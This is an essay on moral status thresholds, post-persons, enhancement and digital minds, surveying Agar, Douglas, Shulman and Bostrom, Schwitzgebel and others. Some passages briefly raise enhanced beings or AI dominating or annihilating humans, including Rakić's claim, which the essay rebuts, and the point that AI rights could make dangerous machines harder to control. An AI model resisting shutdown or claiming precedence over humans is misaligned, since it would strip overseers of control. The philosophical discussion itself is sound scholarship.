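Buchanan's main worry about enhancement is that enhanced beings might shut the rest of us out of their more demanding forms of cooperation and have a richer set of rights than ours, even if we all had the same moral status. According to Gray, Buchanan compares enhanced beings to bridge players and the rest of us to people who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's card game. Bridge players may keep Go Fish players out of their game, because someone who can't bid or follow the play can't contribute to it.

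Being left out of the only economy or the only parliament would be much worse than being left out of a card game, which is usually no great loss because the Go Fish players can start their own game at another table. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* mentions children, and also adults with cognitive disabilities who can't understand democratic institutions well enough to take part effectively. Most people think that both groups have the same moral status as everyone else, so equal status doesn't guarantee a say in how society works.

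Most children eventually get a say, and until then they usually have parents to look after their interests. But a human who couldn't follow the politics of enhanced beings at 20 would probably be no better at it by 50.

Exclusion might also be partial. Sparrow argues in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that if we could reliably identify people whose biology makes them more moral than others, they would seem to have a claim to extra influence over political decisions, even if their moral status was no higher. Carter's idea of respect would rule this out, but it concerns how states should treat people, and a strong threshold doesn't imply it.

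Gray is more optimistic about the card players. Enhanced beings could control their moods, so they could switch off their boredom and cooperate with us at our level for as long as we liked. Adults can enjoy Go Fish when they play it with children, and enhanced beings would have far more patience. This is some reason to think that they would include us. But adults who happily play cards with a six-year-old still don't think the child should vote, and enhanced beings' willingness to cooperate with us wouldn't give us a right to be included either.

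Other harms wouldn't depend on anyone's status or rights. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* mentions that enhanced people might outcompete unenhanced people for jobs, or become so different that they no longer sympathised with them. A human lawyer who loses all her clients to a colleague who never needs to sleep is worse off, even if the two have equal moral status.

### Minds that are cheap to make happy

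In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make a distinction much like Douglas's. They consider machine minds that might be conscious and have desires, and describe two ways such a mind could have stronger claims than a human. A "super-patient" has superhuman moral status, while a "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

Super-patients are the same as post-persons, so a strong threshold at personhood rules them out, while a weak one allows them. Both kinds of threshold allow super-beneficiaries. With a weak threshold, a single being could be both a super-patient and a super-beneficiary. If it gained four times as much as a human from some resource and had 1.5 times the status, its claim to that resource would be six times as strong.

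A super-beneficiary need not be cleverer than us. Shulman and Bostrom expect that running a digital mind will eventually cost much less than feeding and housing a human body. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Those minds could be no more capable than an average human, which would put them far below any second threshold.

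Each digital mind might also have more at stake than a human does. Hardware could let digital minds think thousands of times faster than humans, so that they had thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Their pleasures might also be more intense than ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have given us pains more intense than our greatest pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can kill us, while no single meal matters nearly as much to our survival. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance.

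Some super-beneficiaries would make few demands on us. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind whose preference is for there to be at least fourteen stars. On one theory of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the being's preferences, so this mind would do very well without taking anything from anyone. Humans would lose out only to minds that could keep benefiting from resources we also needed.

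### Outnumbered by equals

Digital minds could also outweigh humans simply by being numerous, since software is quick and easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate this possibility with the existence of super-beneficiaries. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but a large population can outweigh humans collectively even if none of its members has a stronger claim than a human.

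Under a strong threshold, equal status protects humans from a superior individual but not from a large number of equals, because each new arrival's claim is as strong as a human's. Suppose that a country of a million people pays everyone a basic income of $1,000 a month. If 99 million digital minds joined it and the budget stayed the same, equal shares would be $10 a month. That might be plenty for a mind on a server, but a human couldn't live on it. Dividing the budget according to who would benefit most would be no better for humans, since the money would go to the minds that were cheapest to run. And if every mind had a vote, the humans would have too few votes to change the rules.

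Shulman and Bostrom observe that this problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism. Even if inviolability means that nobody may kill a human or take her property, her fair share of public money and natural resources shrinks as other beings acquire claims to them.

We could respond by favouring humans because they are our own kind, as most states favour their own citizens over needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They also point out that some digital minds might be part of our communities, as colleagues or assistants, and have closer ties to us than humans on the other side of the world.

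Another response is to adopt rules that apply equally to everyone. If humans could copy themselves, we would probably stop them from winning elections that way, perhaps by making each person share a single vote with all their copies. We might also require people to set aside enough money to support any copies they made. If these rules would be fair to humans, they might be fair to digital minds too. So copies could have equal status without each getting a full vote and a full income, but we couldn't reserve these for humans merely because they are human.

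Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise that doesn't depend on what status digital minds have. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as the first, because digital minds would make the world much richer. If output grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would still be a hundred times the size of today's economy.

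They compare this to the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support. Their examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They think the harder problem is keeping this arrangement in place once humans are heavily outnumbered by minds that think much faster.

### Would enhanced beings matter less?

Gray ties moral status to vulnerability, so he expects enhanced beings to have a lower status than humans. He therefore thinks everyone else is wrong about which group is in danger.

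Gray bases his picture of enhanced beings on existing research. Doctors already implant electrodes in some patients' brains to treat Parkinson's disease and severe depression, and scientists have used light to control particular brain cells in mice. Gray imagines that enhanced people might one day have optical fibres throughout their brains and choose their moods from a menu on a smartwatch. They could feel calm before an operation and block out pain during it. He stresses that this is speculative.

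He then describes a patient who needs an organ from a volunteer at one of two hospitals. The hospitals are identical except that the staff at one don't believe in anaesthetics or painkillers. Clearly the organ should come from the hospital that uses them. Gray argues that an enhanced donor resembles a volunteer at that hospital, so we should prefer an enhanced donor to an ordinary human. He also thinks enhanced passengers should be the last to leave a sinking ship, since they could face the icy water without pain or fear.

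The hospital example gives a good reason for choosing the enhanced donor, but it doesn't show that the donor has a lower status. The volunteers at the two hospitals are ordinary humans with equal status, and the choice between them depends only on how much the operation would hurt. On the ship, being calm would make drowning less unpleasant for the enhanced passengers, but they would still lose the rest of their lives. Gray adds that they would already have experienced more in the same number of years. That may be a reason to let others go first, as people sometimes do for children, but it has little to do with vulnerability.

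The main objection to Gray's account is that many animals seem more vulnerable than humans, so if vulnerability determined status, they would apparently outrank us. A cow, for example, can't call a doctor, plan for the winter or understand that its pain will soon end.

Gray replies that we don't yet know enough about animals' minds to be sure. He suspects their inner lives are much less rich than ours and that they can't feel our deepest kinds of sadness and loss. He thinks that if he is wrong, raising their status might not be so bad, and would certainly be better than how we treat them now.

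This reply creates a problem for Gray's view of enhanced beings. If a cow is less vulnerable than a human because its inner life is less rich, a being with a richer inner life than ours might be more vulnerable than us in the same respect. Gray allows that enhanced beings might have more valuable inner lives than humans. Even if they could reduce their grief, what they had lost would be no less valuable.

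Gray himself mentions Jo Cameron, who feels very little pain or anxiety and compared childbirth to a tickle. She is less vulnerable than most of us in some ways, but it would be absurd to give her a lower moral status. Gray can avoid this conclusion because he thinks status changes only when a being's vulnerability differs from ours along many dimensions. He describes vulnerability as having weak thresholds, so moderate differences among humans don't affect their status. But he has to explain why a much larger difference would, which is the same problem other defenders of weak thresholds face.

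If personhood is a strong threshold, improvements above it can neither raise nor lower a being's status, so Gray is wrong about the status of enhanced beings. But part of his argument still holds, as an instance of Douglas's second reason. If an enhanced being can switch off its pain and a human can't, the human has more to gain from the last dose of morphine and should get it. A strong threshold helps humans here because it rules out a higher status for the enhanced being, which might have given its slight discomfort priority over the human's agony.

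### What equal status would secure

A strong threshold at personhood would protect humans from the danger that worries Agar most, which is that they would become more liable to be sacrificed for the benefit of post-persons. Douglas calls this a meta-harm. If no being could have a higher status than a person, nobody could use a difference in status to justify such a sacrifice.

How much a strong threshold would help humans depends on what protection persons have. For a simple utilitarian, giving everyone the same status means only counting equal interests equally. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on this view, we ought to hand over all our resources to super-beneficiaries, and let humanity die out if it were no longer useful. A strong threshold offers humans much more if every person also has a right not to be killed that is equally strong however much they would lose by dying.

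In that case, if someone at the nuclear reactor had to die to save a town, humans and enhanced workers would have to draw lots. Enhanced beings who shut us out of their parliament would still owe us an explanation, since we could understand and respond to reasons. A scientist who wanted to give a human a fatal disease to cure others would need a reason that would equally justify giving it to one of her enhanced colleagues. She could not argue that "it's only a human", though many people now accept "it's only a monkey" as part of the case for an experiment.

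## Would it be wrong to create beings of higher status?

If personhood is only a weak threshold, someone might one day be able to create a post-person. Agar thinks it would be wrong even to risk doing so. His objection is that post-persons would have needs that rightly came before ours, not that they would be cruel or greedy. He thinks we can avoid having to meet those needs by not creating post-persons.

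### Needs that nobody has to create

Suppose you get a puppy. It needs a walk every lunchtime, so you stop visiting your grandfather, who relied on your company. Now that you have the puppy, you do have to walk it. But you had no obligation to get one, and your grandfather could reasonably object that you shouldn't have. Agar sees post-persons similarly, except that their claims would also be stronger than ours. Once they existed, they could permissibly sacrifice humans for large benefits, not only in emergencies, and humans would probably get too little in return. Since we have no obligation to create them, he concludes that we should avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that might produce them.

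Agar is not certain that post-persons are possible, or that their existence would be bad for us. He compares his argument to the case for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Climate models don't predict disaster with certainty, but it would be bad enough to justify cuts anyway. Burning fossil fuels gives many people jobs and profits, but these don't outweigh the possible harm to others. Agar's argument likewise needs only a moderate probability of a very bad outcome, and he can admit that some people would gain.

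The probability is harder to estimate for post-persons, though. Scientists can check climate models against temperature records, whereas Agar relies on a chain of philosophical claims. A status above personhood must be possible, enhancement must be able to reach it, the higher status must permit sacrificing humans, and humans must not get enough in return. If each claim had a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 13 per cent. That is still far from negligible, since few people would board a plane with a 13 per cent chance of crashing.

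Francis Fukuyama has warned that posthumans might enslave us. Agar sets this danger aside by assuming that post-persons would treat humans exactly as humans deserve. He imagines an orderly transition to a "mixed" society of persons and post-persons. Climate change could also be orderly. If farmland disappeared and officials shared out the remaining food fairly, someone who went hungry would have a complaint against the people who caused the shortage, but not against the officials. Similarly, if post-persons chose a human for a fatal experiment, she could not accuse them of acting wrongly, but she could object to the decision to create them.

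This assumption limits the evidence Agar can use, but it also makes his argument hard to rebut, because better behaviour by post-persons would not remove the harm he describes.

### Would humans get enough in return?

Agar doubts that post-persons would make up for what we lost, even though they might cure our diseases and make us rich, because he thinks a lower moral status gives a being more protection from harm than claim to benefits. Rhesus monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, but a doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for an expensive new therapy would face fierce criticism. It would also seem a serious mistake to use new building techniques to make stimulating homes for sheep while people still needed better housing. Agar infers that post-persons would attend to our needs only after meeting all of their own. Our best hope would be for technology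 to produce so much that nobody had to wait.

Douglas's objection that animals' situation today partly reflects mistreatment applies here too. Whether monkeys would be worse off in a world of people who never mistreated them depends on how much people must compensate animals for harming them. Agar doesn't discuss this. Perhaps people who experiment on monkeys owe other monkeys the resulting medical treatments, or a large and well-protected forest. If these duties were strict enough to leave animals no worse off overall, Agar would have no grounds for expecting post-persons to leave us worse off.

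Nothing can compensate a monkey that dies in the experiment. But most of the harm that concerns Agar is that humans would become more liable to be sacrificed. All humans would share this harm, and benefits could make up for it. Suppose post-persons occasionally sacrificed humans, which raised each human's annual risk of death by one in 100,000, but also cured diseases, which lowered it by one in 1,000. Every human would then have a better chance of surviving the year. If post-persons sacrificed humans as often as researchers now sacrifice mice, no plausible set of cures would make up for the added risk.

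### Harms that are outweighed but not compensated

A benefit compensates someone for a harm if it leaves her no worse off overall. Benefits to other people can't compensate her, but they may outweigh the harm and make it permissible to cause it. An ambulance siren wakes people who will never need an ambulance and who get nothing in return for their lost sleep, but the lives it saves justify using it. Douglas argues that even if nothing compensated humans for what they lost through the creation of post-persons, other benefits might outweigh that loss.

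Douglas imagines a world with all the sentient animals in ours but no persons, where a God-like observer has to decide whether to add some. If persons exist, the animals' lives will get worse, partly because the animals will become more liable to sacrifice, and nothing will compensate them. But many of the persons will have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that creating persons would be wrong, because the value of their lives gives the observer a reason to create them. The lives of post-persons might be far more fulfilling than ours, so we might have a similar reason to create post-persons.

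Persons may not be the best judges of this case, because their intuition that persons were worth creating may well be self-serving. The example also involves harm to animals, not persons. Someone who accepts what Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" could allow the observer to harm animals to create new and better lives, but forbid anyone to harm persons to do so.

It also matters whether the people making the sacrifice have chosen it. You may give a stranger your own kidney but not your neighbour's, however much good it would do. Similarly, humans would be making their own sacrifice if they all agreed to live alongside post-persons, but a few laboratories that decided for everyone would be imposing that sacrifice on others.

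Douglas adds that post-persons might start out as ordinary humans. If they kept their identities through enhancement, becoming post-persons would benefit them by making them less liable to be sacrificed. Even someone who sees no reason to create happy beings can accept a reason to benefit people who already exist.

This reply depends on the people surviving the change. In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, Crutchfield mentions his earlier argument that moral enhancement can disrupt someone's psychology so much that it changes their personal identity. If that happened, the volunteer would cease to exist, and someone else would have the higher status.

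Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, offers another reply. Ordinary humans might have less immunity to permissible harm if others had a higher status, but the overall distribution of immunity across beings need not be worse. Suppose ten people each have 10 units of immunity. Five become post-persons and rise to 16, while the other five fall to 8. The total rises from 100 to 120, but the people with the least immunity have less than before.

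Someone who cares only about the total amount of immunity will prefer the new distribution, while someone who cares about equality will prefer the old one. If we instead ask whether each being has as much immunity as its properties justify, neither distribution is worse, since we are assuming that the post-persons' greater immunity is justified. Anyone who thinks unequal immunity is bad in itself also has to say whether the existing gap between humans and sheep is bad.

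### Is Agar biased in favour of humans?

Buchanan separates three easily confused questions: whether the arrival of post-persons would harm mere persons, whether it would harm them wrongfully, and whether mere persons should try to avoid it. He thinks people too often assume that the answer to the first is yes. The beings DeGrazia imagines in 2145 are so morally enhanced that they might solve many of our problems. They would not exploit us, and they would presumably understand that we want to run our own lives. If they treated us this well, we might benefit overall from giving up our position as the beings with the highest status.

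Buchanan thinks we could lose out overall without anyone having wronged us. We might only lose privileges we do not deserve, like an aristocrat whose country abolishes titles. Agar could reply that we do deserve our present protection. If it depends on nobody having a higher status, we are fully entitled to it today, and creating post-persons would take it away.

Persson accepts that post-persons are possible. His main objection in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* is that Agar infers too quickly that what is bad for mere persons is bad overall. Post-persons might gain enough to outweigh what mere persons lost, and Persson thinks Agar has not shown otherwise. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Persson thinks that creating post-persons would be good, all else being equal, but that we are not obliged to do it. He also doubts that humans would lose. Catholic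 Exchange's *Dangerous* (2012), a news article about the commentaries, quotes him saying that morally wiser post-persons could help mere persons "avoid catastrophe".

Agar denies that he is merely biased. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* calls his answer "Rawlsian" because it puts the interests of the worst off before those of the better off. Humans would probably be the worst off in a mixed society. Agar (2013) therefore argues in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* that even significant benefits for radically enhanced beings could not morally compensate for victimising the unenhanced. He thinks the harm justifies a ban on radical enhancement.

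A concern for the worst off doesn't always favour equality, though. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit them. If post-persons left humans healthier and safer than before, this part of Rawls's theory would give no reason to prevent post-persons from existing. So Agar's answer to Persson still depends on his claim that humans would not get enough in return.

Agar also has to say who counts among the worst off. If sentient animals do, the same principle might have forbidden Douglas's observer to create humans. If only persons do, Agar needs a reason for excluding animals that post-persons could not use to exclude us.

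Two other commentators doubted that creating post-persons would be wrong. Hauskeller held that creating enhanced humans would not be morally wrong even if they did have a higher status. Wasserman questioned whether someone's costly needs are a reason not to create them. Catholic Exchange reports that he found a future dominated by post-humans too unclear to justify much alarm, and compared Agar to a "reluctant parent" who dwells on the worst case.

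Parents create needy beings, and we rarely think they act wrongly. A new baby's needs often come before its older sister's, and she has no say in whether it is born. But its birth doesn't make it permissible to sacrifice her for its benefit. Wasserman's comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that it is wrong to create needs that burden others, but a weaker reply to the claim that it is wrong to reduce other people's protection.

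### What would post-persons actually do?

Sparrow thinks the most important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice us, rather than whether they would be justified in doing so. Humans abuse sentient animals "to a grotesque degree" even though those animals' suffering matters, and exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as some humans do. Sparrow suspects this is more than carelessness, because mistreating beings with a lower status may be part of how a society marks out those with a higher one.

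Sparrow counts this mistreatment as evidence, whereas Douglas excludes it because of Agar's assumption. If Agar dropped the assumption, his argument would be less vulnerable to Douglas's first objection, but it would then depend on a prediction about how post-persons would behave.

Crutchfield predicts the opposite, that moral post-persons would put our interests before their own. He reasons from moral exemplars, people whose acquired traits we admire even after careful reflection. One of them is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector who helped Jews hide from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov and risked his life to bring them food and medicine. They paid him at first, but he soon made saving them his mission. Crutchfield expects moral post-persons to be at least as good as the best humans, so he concludes that self-interest gives us a reason to create them.

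If he is right, the difference between being permitted to sacrifice someone and doing it matters a great deal. Nobody could have required Socha to risk his life, but he did. Post-persons might similarly give up their places in the lifeboat, even if they were entitled to them.

But Crutchfield's moral post-persons are beings with greatly improved moral capacities, and virtue is not the same as moral status. A being whose practical reasoning gave it a higher status might be no kinder than we are. If we want kind and reliable helpers, we could try to create beings with Socha's character and a human level of intelligence. They would have no obvious claim to a higher status, so we might get the benefits Crutchfield describes without reducing our own protection.

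Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, avoids this objection by making virtue part of what gives post-persons their status. His post-persons always act on their moral beliefs, while humans often fail to do what they know they ought to do, and he considers this a difference in kind. He expects post-persons to be reluctant to destroy us, because many humans are reluctant to wipe out chimpanzees or dogs, and because post-persons would owe their existence to our choice.

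Rakić goes further and argues that we have a duty to create them. Since morally enhanced beings make better moral judgments than we do, he thinks that even their decision to annihilate us would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive. This doesn't follow, because someone with better judgment can still be wrong in a particular case, as a good doctor can misdiagnose a patient. Nor does consistently acting on one's moral beliefs make them true. An inquisitor who burned every heretic he thought he should burn would not be morally better than one who sometimes lost his nerve. Even if we ought to improve our own judgment, a duty to create others with better judgment would need a further argument.

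Buchanan warns that before we create beings as good as those that Crutchfield and Rakić describe, we might create earlier versions that are powerful enough to threaten us but not morally enhanced enough to be safe. He thinks the arrival of post-persons could be very good for us if they were morally excellent enough and we could avoid this phase, but engineers rarely get a new technology right the first time.

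### A decision with numbers

Suppose a laboratory can create beings at 200 on the earlier scale of capacity, where humans range from 10 to 30. Its advisers think there is a 40 per cent chance that personhood is a weak threshold, meaning that a higher status is possible. If it is, they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a being at 200 would exceed the next threshold. The chance that the new beings would be post-persons is therefore 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5).

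The table gives invented figures for the effects on well-being. The effect on existing humans includes any cures and inventions they would receive. The new beings' lives are equally good whatever their status turns out to be.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on existing humans | Well-being in the new beings' lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new beings are post-persons | 20% | −100 | +50 |
| The new beings are our equals | 80% | +10 | +50 |
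| Expected value | | −12 | +50 |

If only the effects on existing humans count, the laboratory should cancel the project, because the expected result is a loss of 12. If the good lives of the new beings also count in full, the expected result is a gain of 38 and the project looks worthwhile. If their lives count for a fraction *w* of their full value, the expected result is 50*w* − 12, which is positive when *w* is above 0.24.

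The verdict also depends on the probability *p* that the new beings would be post-persons. Existing humans expect to gain 10 − 110*p*, which becomes a loss once *p* exceeds about 9 per cent. If the new beings' lives count in full, the total expected gain is 60 − 110*p*, which becomes a loss only when *p* exceeds about 55 per cent. Between 9 and 55 per cent, the verdict depends on how much the new beings' good lives count as a reason to create them.

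Many people think that the prospect of a happy life is no reason to conceive a child, although the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to. Others think that a world with more good lives is better, so there is some reason to create them even if nobody is obliged to. Douglas's case for creating entirely new post-persons appeals to reasons of this kind.

Agar's premise that we have no obligation to create post-persons doesn't settle this disagreement. You have no obligation to open a bakery, but the pleasure it would give your customers is still a reason for the neighbours to accept some extra traffic. Agar needs the stronger claim that the good lives of post-persons give us no reason to create them, or give us a reason too weak to justify the risk to humans.

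He could also object to adding up gains and losses in this way. Suppose we partly follow his Rawlsian answer and give losses to humans triple weight. The possible loss of 100 then counts as 300, and the expected result is (0.2 × −300) + (0.8 × 10) + 50 = −2. The laboratory should narrowly decide against the project, even if the new beings' lives count in full.

The calculation would change if the gain of 50 went to volunteers who became post-persons and kept their identities. They already exist, so nobody could dismiss their gain as belonging to merely possible beings. Agar's argument would then depend entirely on giving priority to those who remained mere persons.

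### Minds of uncertain status

The second outcome may be worse than it looks in the table. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior post-human, and doesn't know whether the post-human has a higher status or the same one. According to the chapter, the rescuer should save the post-human. Saving the human would be wrong if the post-human has a higher status, and if the two have the same status, it isn't wrong to save either.

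If this is right, it could be right to save the post-human over the human in every such rescue, even if personhood is a strong threshold, merely because nobody is sure that it is. A one in a thousand chance that the post-human had a higher status would be enough to favour saving it. One could object that equals are entitled to a fair chance, so if the two are equals, saving the post-human without tossing a coin might wrong the human. Both saving the post-human outright and tossing a coin would then carry some risk of wronging someone.

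It is similarly uncertain whether an AI system would have any moral status. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a machine that has a 15 per cent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription would be like exposing a human to a 15 per cent risk of death for the same purpose. But if we gave such machines full rights and they had no experiences at all, we might sacrifice real human interests for nothing. Rights could also make dangerous machines harder to control, since switching one off might count as killing it and testing one in a simulated world might count as deceiving it.

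If the threshold is weak, mistakes about moral status could do more harm. People might treat a being of higher status than their own as property, or sacrifice a human for a machine they had mistaken for a post-person. Schwitzgebel also points out that an AI system might reason as well as a human but have few pleasures, or feel intense pleasure but hardly reason at all. Even if we knew exactly what its mind was like, we might disagree about which capacities determined its status.

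*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) applies Agar's worry to machines. Artificial agents with superhuman moral status could have a legitimate dominant claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. Shulman and Bostrom add that such minds could contribute immense value to the world, and that disregarding their interests could be a moral catastrophe. They recommend planning which kinds of digital minds to create.

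One of Douglas's replies to Agar is that gaining a higher status could benefit the person who gains it. This doesn't apply to an AI system built from scratch, because no existing person becomes the new being. The case for building an artificial post-person must therefore depend on how it would benefit others or on the value of its own life.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider machines that would be our equals. They start from Rawls's later work, in which having the two moral powers is necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society in questions of political justice. They argue that an AI system could have both powers without being sentient. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, assumes that an entirely nonconscious machine would not be a person in the full moral sense. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, a nonsentient machine with both powers would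 share our status, but we might owe it different treatment because it would differ from us, for example in what it needs to keep existing.

They don't think that current systems have the two moral powers or that future ones will develop them spontaneously. Engineers would probably have to build these powers in on purpose. That would give us more control over creating artificial persons than Agar expects us to have over enhancement, where someone trying only to improve memory or reasoning might create a post-person by accident. They urge states and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to move towards creating artificial persons.

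### What each view implies

The line between moderate and radical enhancement is not obvious. *Weak transhumanism* suggests that an enhancement is probably radical if it provokes serious debate about whether it changes someone's moral status. But this isn't a definition, since an enhancement that let someone run at 100 miles an hour would be radical without giving anyone a reason to think her status had changed. The article also presents moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement. This matters most if the next threshold is weak, because a series of small improvements could eventually take someone past it.

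The table assumes that any threshold is at personhood and that moral status depends on cognitive capacity. In the weak threshold column, "moderate" follows Agar's usage and means improvements that stay within the range where moral status is level.

| Decision | Strong threshold | Weak threshold | Scalar view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate enhancement of existing persons | Nobody's status changes. The decision depends on other effects, such as health and competition for jobs. | Nobody's status changes, but repeated improvements could eventually lead past the next threshold. | Every gain in the relevant capacity raises status a little, so enhanced people count for slightly more than others. |
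| Radical enhancement of existing persons | The result is a post-human with our status. Agar's argument doesn't apply, though the post-human may still have stronger interests. | The result may be a post-person. Agar's argument applies if the risk is high enough, but the enhanced person may benefit if she survives the change. | The result is a being with a much higher status. Stopping earlier makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it. |
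| Creation of new minds, including AI | A machine that qualifies as a person is our equal, however capable it is. Very large numbers of such machines could still leave humans with little. | A machine could rank below us, equal to us or above us. Designers could avoid creating post-persons by staying below the next threshold, but nobody knows where it is. | A machine with more of the relevant capacity than a human has a higher status. Even a slightly superior design raises Agar's worry to a small degree. |
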